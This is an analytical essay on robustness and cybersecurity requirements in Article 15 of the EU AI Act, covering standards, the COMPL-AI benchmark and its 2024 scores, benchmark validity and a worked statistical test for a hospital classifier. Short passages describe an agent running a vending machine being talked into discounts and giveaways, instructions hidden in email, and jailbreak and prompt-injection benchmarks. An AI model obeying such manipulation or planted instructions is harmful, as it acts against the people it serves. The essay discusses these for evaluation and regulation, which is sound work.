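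### How much robustness is enough

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", which sounds much stricter. Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by reading the first as a general principle and the second as what that principle means for robustness, so the appropriate level is the highest possible one. They add that other articles limit what a provider has to do. Under Article 8, the system's purpose and the state of the art are taken into account, and Article 9 allows providers to balance requirements against one another and to leave some risk, provided it is acceptable.

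It is unclear how much the stricter wording adds once these limits apply. A provider could nearly always add another backup, but must be able to stop at some point. The reference to the state of the art probably matters more in practice, because a level of robustness that is acceptable today may not be in five years. The Act gives no metric or acceptance threshold for robustness.

The Act also does not define "consistent" performance. Machine learning researchers often measure consistency by the variance of a metric over time, and Nolte and colleagues consider this a possible reading of the term. But variance ignores the order of the results. Suppose one system's accuracy alternates each month between 92% and 88%, while another's is 92% for six months and 88% for the next six. Both have the same variance over the year, but the second system may be getting worse, which a regulator would want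 to know.

The Act also leaves unclear how long performance has to stay consistent. It uses "lifecycle" in Article 15 and "lifetime" elsewhere. The two may be synonyms, or "lifecycle" may include design and development. Article 2(8) exempts systems from the requirements during development, unless the developer tests them in real-world conditions. Nolte and colleagues suggest that "lifecycle" could still mean that developers should consider robustness from the design stage, instead of checking it just before release.

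Providers also choose which accuracy metric to use, and this can change how robust a system appears. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A classifier detects 40 of them and raises 20 false alarms, so it classifies 97% of patients correctly. At a new hospital with the same mix of patients, it detects only 25 and raises 15 false alarms. Its accuracy is still 96%, but the share of sick patients it detects has fallen from 80% to 50%. A provider who reported only accuracy could call the classifier robust. Nolte and colleagues call for research on such "robustness hacking" and want standards to explain how providers should choose a metric. They also read the Act as requiring separate accuracy figures for the groups of people the system will be used on.

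Article 15 applies to whole systems, not just models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers should assess each component, including sensors, databases and user interfaces, and combine the results. They acknowledge that technical solutions can depend on one another, which is a serious difficulty for this approach. For example, a camera and a classifier may each pass their own tests but fail together if the camera compresses images in a way the classifier's test set did not include.

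### Accidents and attacks

In Article 15, robustness concerns unintentional causes of failure and cybersecurity concerns deliberate ones. Nolte and colleagues therefore match the Act's "robustness" with natural robustness, which they call non-adversarial, and its "cybersecurity" with adversarial robustness, although cybersecurity also includes much else, such as protection against model theft. On this reading, a high score on RobustBench, which measures adversarial robustness, would be evidence for meeting the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15(5) rather than the robustness requirement in Article 15(4).

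This mapping is useful, but its authors present it only as a simple explanatory model. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 complicates it by covering both accidental and deliberate threats, which gives "cybersecurity" a broader meaning there than in the AI Act. The AI Act treats a system certified under the 2019 law as meeting its cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the certificate covers them.

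Some failures are also hard to classify as problems of robustness or of cybersecurity. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude that ran a vending machine at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*. It lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. In an earlier trial at Anthropic's own office, staff had talked it into steep discounts. A vending machine is unlikely to count as high-risk, but an agent that handled welfare payments might be open to the same kind of persuasion. People who talk a system into a bad decision are exploiting a weakness on purpose, which suggests a cybersecurity problem. But they may also be ordinary users, and Article 15(4), which covers robustness, mentions errors that arise from interaction with people.

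The classification matters because Articles 15(4) and 15(5) set different duties. Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, while Article 15(5) requires them only to be "resilient" to attacks, with measures appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the standard for robustness is slightly higher, perhaps because providers have more control over faults than over attackers. Article 15(4) also calls for both technical and organizational measures, while Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions.

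Article 15(5) lists specific threats: tampering with training data or pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws". The last term has no established meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues think it should mean flaws that let someone exploit a vulnerability specific to AI. To identify such vulnerabilities, they propose imagining that the AI model is replaced with a program that follows fixed rules written by people, and asking whether the weakness would disappear. Instructions hidden in an email would no longer work, so that weakness is specific to AI. A stolen administrator's password is not an AI-specific weakness, because it would still work after the replacement.

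Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act treats robustness too narrowly for agents. They consider robustness the most suitable of Article 15's requirements because it concerns stable behaviour in changing conditions, while many of an agent's tasks have no single correct answer to measure accuracy against. But the Act mainly addresses technical faults, with backups and shutdown mechanisms as the remedy, and an agent that pursues its goal in a way its user never intended may have no faulty component. The criticism seems fair for the examples in Article 15(4), but less so for its general wording. Under Recital 75, high-risk systems should also be resilient to "unexpected situations" and to harmful behaviour that results from their own limitations.

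### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. Article 55 applies to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could significantly affect public safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, conduct and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

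Nolte and colleagues found no equivalent duty of robustness for any general-purpose model. A provider does not have to show that its model copes with noisy data or a distribution shift. They suggest that this omission may result from the Act's politics, since the Commission's first draft did not address these models and lawmakers added the rules during negotiations. They also ask whether "adequate" cybersecurity is a lower standard than the "appropriate" level required of high-risk systems. The English wording could mean this, but the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions each use a single word for both, so the difference is probably accidental.

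Guldimann and colleagues, by contrast, cite Article 55's requirement of model evaluation, including adversarial testing, as a reason to test the robustness of models with systemic risk. Nolte and colleagues' reading seems closer to the text, because the purpose of that testing is to identify and reduce systemic risks, and a language model that gives worse answers when a question contains typos does not obviously pose such a risk.

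A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can meet these duties. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the code requires providers to assess at least four risks: loss of control, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also test models as parts of larger systems, for example with tools. This could reveal some failures of robustness in agents, but only those that bear on one of the assessed risks.

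The gap matters most to companies that build high-risk systems on someone else's model. A company that uses a general-purpose language model to sort job applications has to meet Article 15 for the whole system. The model's provider must supply enough information for a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations, but Gardhouse and colleagues consider this obligation underspecified. A provider might offer only general warnings, and the Act gives the company few ways to demand more. The company would then have to do most of the robustness testing itself, without access to the training data.

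### Dates, standards and guidelines

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, under Article 113. The duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15, do not apply yet. Another law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as Gardhouse and colleagues report. The Council of the EU gave the Omnibus final approval on 29 June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, according to *The National Law Review*.

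The EU usually regulates products by setting general requirements in law and leaving the details to technical standards. If the Commission accepts a standard for this purpose, the standard becomes "harmonised", and a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then show compliance in another way.

The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce standards for the Act, including specifications for robustness and cybersecurity, by 30 April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in September 2026 Schnitzer and colleagues described the standards as still in progress and at risk of further delay. CEN and CENELEC have adopted part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 as a European document, but that part contains no requirements.

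Article 96 also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 15. Nolte and colleagues hope that these and the standards will define consistent performance and specify the required level of robustness and which accuracy metric to use. The Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 cover which systems are high-risk and therefore subject to Article 15. Under this draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if those materials suggest that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If the Commission keeps this rule, Article 15 could apply to many chatbots and agents whose providers never had a particular high-risk use in mind.

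### General or specific standards

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards can give providers enough guidance. They say a useful test of robustness depends on the use case, the data and the model. For example, a system that reads CT scans may have to cope with different scanners, radiation doses and patient sizes. The type of data determines which perturbations make sense: testers can blur an image or add typos to a text. A model's design also affects its weaknesses. Batch normalization, a common technique for training neural networks, tends to increase accuracy but makes some models more vulnerable to attack.

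They also argue that vague standards leave too much for providers to interpret. The Commission's request to the standards bodies supports this argument, because it calls for sector-specific specifications where appropriate. The planned standards are still mostly general.

They propose general standards to define shared terms and principles, and standards for each field to identify its main risks and where in a system's life they arise. A public repository would hold benchmarks, examples of good practice, and lessons from regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision. Providers could propose new methods for the repository, which would keep it more up to date than a printed standard.

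There is also a good case for general standards. The Act covers toys, exam grading and border control, and the standards bodies have struggled to produce even one set of documents on time. Writing a separate standard for every field would take much longer, and small fields might never get one. A product that belongs to two fields could face conflicting rules. Shared definitions also help regulators compare evidence from different companies. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 shows that a general standard can include substantive requirements, such as a threshold, without prescribing particular perturbations.

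The layered approach keeps most of these advantages because it adds specific standards to the general ones without replacing them. Its weakest part is probably the repository. A provider has an interest in proposing tests that its own products pass, so someone independent would have to decide which tests to admit. The legal effect of a test in the repository is also unclear, because the presumption of compliance depends on a text that the Commission has accepted, and the repository would keep changing. Finally, Tamponi and colleagues treat robustness as stability under changes in input. Article 15(4) also covers faults within the system, so standards based on their analysis would need to add tests for crashed servers and broken sensors.

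### COMPL-AI's tests

While the standards bodies were at work, Guldimann and colleagues from the university ETH Zurich, the research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI tried to turn the Act into tests for language models. They published the result, COMPL-AI, in 2024. To build it, they started from the principles in recital 27, derived technical requirements from the Act's articles, and chose existing benchmarks for each requirement. COMPL-AI has no official status, and they stress that its results are not legally binding.

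They identified three technical requirements for the principle of technical robustness and safety: "robustness and predictability", "cyberattack resilience" and "corrigibility". Five tests represent robustness and predictability, and two represent cyberattack resilience.

| Test | The model's task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU robustness | Answer 500 exam questions with ten kinds of change, such as typos, dialect or synonyms | Accuracy with the changes divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1 |
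| BoolQ contrast set | Answer a yes-no question after seeing a similar question with the opposite answer | Accuracy |
| IMDB contrast set | Judge a film review after someone has edited it to reverse its opinion | Accuracy |
| Monotonicity | Forecast a quantity that can only move in one direction, such as the pole vault record, for five future dates | How closely the forecasts follow the right order |
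| Self-check consistency | Describe a topic, then write each sentence again from its main facts | Higher when the two versions contradict each other less often |
| Tensor Trust | Guard a password against attacks written by players of an online game | Share of attacks that fail |
| LLM RuLES | Obey set rules in 14 scenarios, such as keeping a secret | Share of test cases with no broken rule |

The monotonicity score uses Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which is 1 when the forecasts are in exactly the right order and −1 when the order is reversed. To get a score between 0 and 1, Guldimann and colleagues calculate

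score = (1 + ρ) / 2

If a model swaps its forecasts for the last two of the five dates, ρ is 0.9 and the score is 0.95. The test checks only the order of the forecasts, so a model could get a full score for predicting that pole vaulters will soon clear 20 metres and later 30.

All scores run from 0 to 1. Guldimann and colleagues average the test scores for each requirement, then average the requirement scores for each principle. They justify equal weights by pointing out that the Act does not rank its requirements.

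### The scores of 2024

The tests covered 12 language models, nine with public parameters and three commercial ones. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the scores are mainly useful for judging the tests.

| Model | Robustness and predictability | Cyberattack resilience | Technical robustness and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
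| Llama 3 70B | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Yi 34B | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

Guldimann and colleagues conclude that small models tend to be less robust. The table generally supports this, but a model's age seems to matter too. Llama 3 8B scored almost as well on robustness as Llama 2 70B, an older model nearly nine times its size.

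GPT-4 Turbo's lead over Claude 3 Opus in robustness comes almost entirely from missing results. Guldimann and colleagues could run only two of the five tests on Claude, monotonicity and self-check consistency. GPT-4 Turbo averaged about 0.83 on those two and Claude about 0.82. GPT-4 Turbo's total is higher because it also includes the other three tests, on which the model did very well.

The five tests also differ in how well they separate the models. On MMLU robustness, the 11 models with a result all scored between 0.94 and 1.00. These scores do not show that small changes to a question were harmless, because each is an average over ten kinds of change. A model whose accuracy halved under one kind and stayed the same under the other nine would still get 0.95.

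The contrast sets produced most of the differences between models, with scores from 0.25 to 0.87 on BoolQ and from 0.12 to 0.99 on IMDB. But the design of the BoolQ test makes its results hard to interpret. The model sees the original question with its correct answer, and the correct answer to the new question is always the opposite. A model could therefore score 1 by always reversing the answer it was shown, 0 by repeating it, and 0.5 by guessing. Four of the models scored between 0.25 and 0.35, which suggests that they often copied the first answer. This is a weakness, but it may be more in handling examples in a prompt than in detecting small changes of meaning.

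Suppose a useless program took the five tests, always choosing answer A in the exam, guessing on both contrast sets, putting its forecasts in random order and describing every topic with the same empty sentence. It would score 1 on MMLU robustness, because its accuracy would never change, and 1 on self-check consistency, because its descriptions would never contradict each other. It would score about 0.5 on each of the other three tests. Its average would be 0.70, higher than the averages of five of the 12 models.

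### Requirements without an adequate test

Guldimann and colleagues found no test for corrigibility. They took the term from Article 7, which lets the Commission consider how easily people could correct or reverse a system's output when it decides which further uses to classify as high-risk. The term has no clear technical definition, and how easily an output can be corrected or reversed depends largely on parts of the system other than the model. For example, a bank can reverse a wrong payment more easily if it holds payments for a day, whichever model it uses. The average for technical robustness and safety therefore covers only two of its three requirements.

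Explainability, which belongs to the principle of transparency, had no suitable test either. Tests for other requirements revealed little. Every model got full marks for protecting personal data, because the test could only check whether a model had memorized particular email addresses that might not have been in its training data. Guldimann and colleagues could not assess the quality of the training data, because no developer had made it available. They concluded that no model they examined fully complied with the Act, mainly because developers had disclosed too little about training. They did not base this conclusion on the robustness scores, and they say they cannot judge compliance from a score without agreed standards.

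### Do the tests measure what Article 15 demands?

COMPL-AI's tests cover only a small part of Article 15(4). They use typos and dialect, which are plausible inconsistencies in a system's environment, and check whether a model contradicts itself, which could be described as unpredictable behaviour. But the article also concerns faults within the system, and COMPL-AI examines the model in isolation. It does not test how a system handles a lost database connection or a corrupted file, or whether a backup takes over. Guldimann and colleagues address the rule on feedback loops with benchmarks for social bias, reasoning that avoiding biased outputs is the first step. The model does not learn from its own outputs in these benchmarks, so they cannot show whether a feedback loop makes the bias worse.

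The tests also do not measure whether a system performs consistently throughout its lifecycle, as Article 15(1) requires. Each model was tested at one point in time, and "predictability" in COMPL-AI means agreement between a model's own statements. To learn anything about consistency over the lifecycle, a provider would have to repeat the tests after each update and as the system's users and data change.

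The content of the tests may matter even more. The Act's requirements for a high-risk system depend on its intended purpose, and few such systems answer general exam questions. A university that uses a language model to assess applications needs to know whether the results stay the same when a school uses a different grading scale, an applicant submits a poor scan or an applicant writes in a second language. It would also need to check this separately for different groups of applicants. A score of 0.98 on misspelled MMLU questions is weak evidence about any of this. Tamponi and colleagues' argument for specific standards is strong here, though a general suite can still help in choosing which model to examine more closely.

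The two attack tests are closer to the wording of Article 15(5), since both check whether users can make a model break its instructions. Claude 3 Opus withstood 84% of the Tensor Trust attacks and GPT-4 Turbo about 66%, but GPT-4 Turbo did better on LLM RuLES, with 88% against 76%. Resistance to attack evidently varies considerably between two fairly similar tests. Both use fixed prompts that nobody adapted to the model under test. Neither test covers poisoned training data or stolen parameters. Some of those threats depend on how a company protects its computers and data, which no set of prompts can test.

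## Where benchmark scores and framework requirements differ

Most of the gaps in COMPL-AI arise because researchers designed its benchmarks to compare models, while the AI Act is about whether a particular system will work acceptably where people use it. The table compares a typical robustness score from a research paper with the requirements of NIST, ISO/IEC and the AI Act. Both columns have exceptions. For example, Rabanser and colleagues tested whole agents and recorded how serious the agents' mistakes were.

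| Point of comparison | Typical benchmark score | Framework requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A trained model | A whole system, including sensors, software and the people who run it |
| Changes | A list the testers chose | The conditions of use and, for NIST, uses nobody anticipated |
| Standard | Better than a rival | Good enough for a purpose |
| Deliberate attacks | A branch of robustness | Mainly security for NIST and the AI Act, but part of robustness in the ISO/IEC draft |
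| Failure | A loss of accuracy | Also the harm that results, and whether the system fails safely |
| Period | One test of one version | The system's whole life |

### Why the differences matter

A model's score doesn't determine how robust the whole system is. The rest of the system can make up for a weak model. Suppose a classifier misreads 12% of foggy images, but the system catches three-quarters of these errors and sends the images to a person who reads them correctly. Only 3% of foggy images then lead to a wrong result. A system with a strong model can still be fragile, for instance if its software sometimes attaches an image to the wrong patient's record.

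*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into checks an assessor could carry out. It lists seven for technical robustness and safety: stress tests, detection of drift in the data, deliberate fault injection, backup components, attacks by a "red team", handover to a person, and calibration (whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy). It assigns only calibration to the model itself. The other six concern the data, the organization's processes or the final product. Another team might well interpret the Act differently and assign stress tests and red teaming partly to the model, but no score for a model could show that a backup takes over or that a person can step in.

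A score is also limited to the changes on the testers' list, so it is at best indirect evidence about uses that nobody anticipated.

A ranking does not show whether any of the models is good enough. In the earlier invented example, models A and B got 75% and 72% of corrupted images right. A hospital that needs 90% should reject both, and one that needs 70% can accept either and might choose the cheaper. Researchers rarely explain how developers should use their metrics in such decisions. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 74 papers from 2018 to mid-2023 that measured a property such as robustness or fairness as well as performance on the main task. In 62 papers, the researchers tried to improve the extra metric, but 59 papers gave no advice on using it to develop a system. Only one explained concretely how to use it to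 get a better system overall.

A framework's choice of where to put attacks can leave a gap in the evidence. A supplier could fill the robustness section of a report with results on adversarial examples, and a buyer might not notice that nobody had tested the system in fog. A report can avoid this problem, whatever it calls the section, by stating which changes each claim covers.

Accuracy also doesn't measure what happens after a mistake. Suppose system C misreads 40 of 1,000 images and gives every answer with full confidence, while system D misreads 60 but flags 50 of those for a radiologist to check. C is more accurate (96% against 94%), but all 40 of its errors go unchecked, compared with 10 of D's. D is probably safer, unless it also flags so many correct answers that the radiologist stops paying attention.

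Finally, a score applies to the version tested. Buscemi and colleagues point out that the Act calls for continued monitoring after release, so a certificate from a single date is not enough. A company that builds on another firm's hosted language model may find this particularly difficult, because the model can change even when the company's own software does not.

### When a metric replaces the requirement

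Roth and colleagues distinguish a requirement, such as robustness, from the metrics and data sets that people use to specify it. They use the term "specification overfitting" for cases where improving a system's score on the specified metric makes it worse at meeting the requirement or performing its main task. For example, a developer whose classifier fails a test on noisy images could train it on that noise until it passes. This would be specification overfitting if the classifier then did worse on clean or blurred images.

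The AI Act could strengthen this incentive, because providers facing large fines will want a number that settles whether they have complied. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) notes that a provider who breaches its obligations under the Act may be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Roth and colleagues argue that the Act implicitly assumes every requirement has at least one metric that accurately measures whether a system fulfils it. They argue that it also assumes changing a system to satisfy a metric will not harm its overall performance.

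They are right that neither assumption is safe for robustness, but the Act depends on these assumptions less than they suggest. A standard can require a procedure, such as a handover to a person, as well as a metric. The same article of the Act requires both robustness and an appropriate level of accuracy, so a provider who ruined a system's accuracy to pass a robustness test would still be in breach. The danger is greater for properties that no standard measures. For instance, a robustness fix might make a system slower or harder to understand, and the provider would have little legal reason to check.

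### Do researchers mean what NIST means?

Probasco and colleagues concluded that researchers mostly use "robustness" in line with NIST's definition. This is true of the basic idea, since researchers and NIST both want a system to keep performing well when conditions change.

To judge how much this agreement establishes, consider which claims the definition would exclude. Here are four invented ones:

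- A classifier loses two points of accuracy on blurred images, while its rival loses five.
- A classifier keeps 40% accuracy under attack, while its rival keeps 30%.
- A forecasting model gives similar results when trained with different random seeds.
- An agent still completes most bookings when one of its tools fails.

All four concern maintaining performance when something changes, so a reader would probably count them all as consistent with NIST's definition. But they share no test, and a classifier with 40% accuracy would be unfit for most purposes. The definition excludes little beyond papers about the robustness of a bridge or papers that use "robust" only as praise.

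The result would probably differ under NIST's fuller explanation, under which a robust system should also limit harm to people in unexpected settings. Few papers that compare two methods on a fixed data set try to show this. The CSET team also read only titles and abstracts, which rarely include the changes tested or the loss of performance the authors would accept.

CSET's comparison was still worth making, because other keywords were less useful for finding relevant research. Nearly two-thirds of the 50 abstracts containing "bias" used the word in technical phrases such as "inductive bias", which have nothing to do with discrimination. About half of the security papers applied AI to security problems, and another eight mentioned security only in passing, for example by citing food security as a reason to improve an algorithm that monitors crops. About a third of the resilience papers were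 about making something other than AI resilient, such as supply chains or farmed pigs. A policymaker who searches for "robustness" is much more likely to find research about AI systems themselves.

The definition is not too broad for its purpose. Probasco and colleagues at CSET wrote for policymakers who want to know where researchers are making progress and where funding might help. A narrow definition could do harm, because an official who counted only research on worst-case attacks would miss work on hospital scanners and bad weather. With a broad one, the official can find all these papers and then sort them by the changes they cover. But a large number of robustness papers is not evidence that AI systems are becoming robust in NIST's sense. Probasco and colleagues do not claim that it is, and they warn that tracking research by keyword can mislead.

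### Do the tests measure robustness?

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) separates several kinds of evidence for this. Content validity means that the tasks cover the relevant ground. Convergent evidence shows that scores agree with those from other tests of the same thing, while discriminant evidence shows that they do not simply follow scores from tests of something else. Predictive and ecological validity concern whether scores support conclusions about future behaviour and real settings. A test can give the same score every time and still fail on all of these. For example, a robustness test that contained only blurred images might be perfectly repeatable but cover very little of what "robustness" means.

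*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) is the largest review of the question, and it names robustness as one of the abstract properties that are hard to measure. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. The figures below cover benchmarks of all kinds.

| Finding | Share |
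|---|---|
| Papers that define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Definitions that are contested, among papers that give one | 47.8% |
| Papers that offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Papers that compare the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Papers that use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Benchmarks that use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

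These percentages are approximate because the experts had to use judgment. When two of them reviewed the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Bean and colleagues also describe how taking questions from a convenient source can give misleading results. For example, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a language model may do well on it and then fail when the same problems contain larger numbers. A robustness test built from an existing data set can have the same weakness if the people who assembled the data had already removed the difficult cases.

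A benchmark can be valid even if nobody has published evidence that it is, so *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes too far when it concludes from the review that the lack of validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims". *EvalSafetyGap* is more careful about the 16% figure, noting that a missing statistical test does not mean every reported difference is noise. In a framework, however, the provider has to show that the system meets the requirement, so a lack of evidence is reason enough not to accept a score.

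Benchmarks also cover some regulatory concerns much more than others. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to the capabilities of general-purpose models that matter under the AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight or copy itself. The same paper cites a review of 84 publications, in which 83% of the evaluations measured technical performance, 30% considered the people using the system, and 15% did both. It is therefore hard to learn from published results how a system performs with its users.

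Comparing test scores with records of what happened after release would be the most direct way to find out whether scores predict behaviour in use, but few such comparisons exist. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), research that explicitly assesses the validity of AI benchmarks "remains limited", partly because developers seldom publish a model's result on each question. An outsider who has only the overall score cannot tell whether the model fails on the kinds of input that a particular user will have.

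### Scores that follow general ability

Researchers have more evidence on how tests relate to one another. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides a model's general capability. They put 12 common tests of knowledge and reasoning on a common scale and combined them into one number for each model:

capability score = sum over the 12 tests of (weight of the test × model's standardized score)

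They used principal component analysis to choose the weights that make the capability score vary as much as possible between models. For 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 tests. For image classifiers, they measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety score, where a higher safety score always means a safer or more robust model.

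| Robustness test | Content | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong | 0.979 |
| ANLI | Questions about pairs of sentences, written to fool earlier models | 0.815 |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos, paraphrases and other changes | 0.655 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Language tasks with stronger changes to the words | 0.458 |
| GCG | Harmful requests with a string of text found by an algorithm | −0.284 |
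| Human jailbreaks | Harmful requests in wording that people devised to get past refusals | −0.314 |
| PGD on ImageNet | Images altered by up to 8/255 | −0.418 |
| TAP | Harmful requests that another language model rewrites | −0.428 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. ANLI's correlation with capability is well above this, so it ranks models much as another capability test would. AdvGLUE is similar. The unaltered tasks it draws on had a correlation of 0.617 with capability, so the typos and paraphrases hardly changed what the test measured. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the benchmarks across all the areas of safety they studied correlated closely with capability.

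Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety. A company could train a larger model, see its ANLI score rise, and advertise better robustness without having done anything specifically to improve it. Effective robustness and relative corruption error guard against this by accounting for ordinary accuracy, but Ren and colleagues observe that later research on corruptions moved away from such metrics.

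This criticism applies more to research claims than to framework requirements. If a paper claims that a new training method improves robustness, it matters a great deal whether the gain came from general ability. A hospital that needs 90% of poor images read correctly doesn't need to care how the classifier does it. But the hospital could be misled if it took a high score on difficult photographs as a sign that the classifier also resists attack. The negative correlations suggest that more capable models were no better at resisting attack than less capable ones, and may have been worse.

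The weaker results are uncertain, however. With 26 models, a correlation of about −0.3 is compatible with no relationship. The image results come from 63 adversarially trained models, so the figure for PGD may partly reflect the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy among such models. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation with capability does not make a test good. For example, a test that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero.

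Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) followed up with 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They removed benchmarks with saturated scores or formatting problems and analysed the remaining 48. They grouped the benchmarks under 11 concepts, such as reasoning, bias and refusal, and checked whether tests of the same concept ranked the models in similar orders. None of the concepts was robustness, so the results are only indirect evidence about it.

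Tests of the same safety concept often correlated weakly with one another. Some pairs of tests for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content had correlations close to zero or negative. In several other groups of safety tests, including those on ethics and privacy, the tests correlated more strongly with capability than with one another, much as Ren and colleagues had found. Scores for refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) had a strong negative correlation, which is another reason to test both.

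How a test is graded also mattered. Desai and colleagues tried to predict how closely two benchmarks agree from whether they share a concept and whether they share a format (multiple choice, free text with an exact answer, or free text graded by a language model). A shared format had about twice the effect of a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they distinguished only between grading by a language model and all other formats, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. Two robustness tests might therefore rank systems differently because of their graders, even if the changes in both tests are sensible.

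Tests can agree weakly and still be sound. Desai and colleagues point out that safety concepts may have several parts that need not go together. The same is true of robustness, since a classifier can handle fog well and attacks badly. They also found similar results for models released before and after October 2024, so the pattern does not depend on one generation of models. But both studies compare tests only with other tests, so neither can show how well any test predicts behaviour in use.

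### A claim about a new scanner

A benchmark score becomes evidence when someone connects it to a specific claim about robustness. Owotogbe and colleagues describe a robustness audit as a structured assessment of whether the available evidence supports such a claim. As in Freiesleben and Grote's analysis, the claim has to name the behaviour that should stay stable and the changes under which it should do so. It also has to name the system or component and an acceptance threshold.

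Suppose a hospital is replacing its scanner and wants to keep using a diagnostic classifier. Before testing, it writes down the claim that the current version of the classifier has a sensitivity of at least 90% on images from the new scanner, meaning that it detects the disease in at least 90% of patients who have it. The hospital then scans 400 patients whose disease other tests have confirmed, and the classifier detects the disease in 368 of them, or 92%.

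This looks like a pass, but another 400 patients would probably have given a slightly different result. If p is the measured share, n the number of patients and z = 1.96, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.92 and n = 400, the interval runs from about 89% to 94%. The true sensitivity could therefore be below 90%, and the hospital has not yet shown whether the claim is true. If the true sensitivity were exactly 90%, a sample of 400 would still contain 368 or more detected cases about one time in ten.

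The classifier would have had to detect at least 372 of the 400 patients for the whole interval to lie above 90%. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 92% would detect that many only about one time in four, so the sample was too small from the start. If the hospital had tested 900 patients and the classifier had detected 828, again 92%, the lower end of the interval would have been just over 90%.

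The hospital should choose the larger number of patients before it starts a new test. If it kept adding patients and stopped as soon as the whole interval was above 90%, a classifier that did not meet the requirement would have many chances to pass by luck. Lowering the threshold to 88% after seeing the result would be worse, unless the hospital had a medical reason for it.

A good benchmark score might have been a reason to try this classifier. It could not replace the test, because a score for images with artificial noise would not show how the new scanner's images differ from the old ones.

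Even a successful test of 900 patients would leave a lot untested:

| Untested matter | How it could change the conclusion |
|---|---|
| False alarms | A classifier that calls everyone sick has a sensitivity of 100% |
| Early disease | Sensitivity may be lower if most of the test patients had advanced disease |
| Groups of patients | A good overall figure can hide a failure in a small group |
| Rejected images | Staff may have left out blurred scans that the classifier would meet in daily use |
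| Other sites | Another hospital may use the same scanner with different settings |
| The rest of the system | Images may arrive late or damaged, and doctors may ignore a correct result |
| Deliberate alteration | None of the images came from an attacker |
| Later changes | An update to the scanner or classifier could alter the results |

The hospital can check some of these with the data it already has. Suppose that 40 of the first 400 patients were children and that the classifier detected 30 of them, or 75%. It would then have detected 338 of the 360 adults, or 94%. The interval for children, about 60% to 86%, is entirely below 90%, so the hospital would have good evidence that the classifier fails for them, although the overall result was close to a pass.

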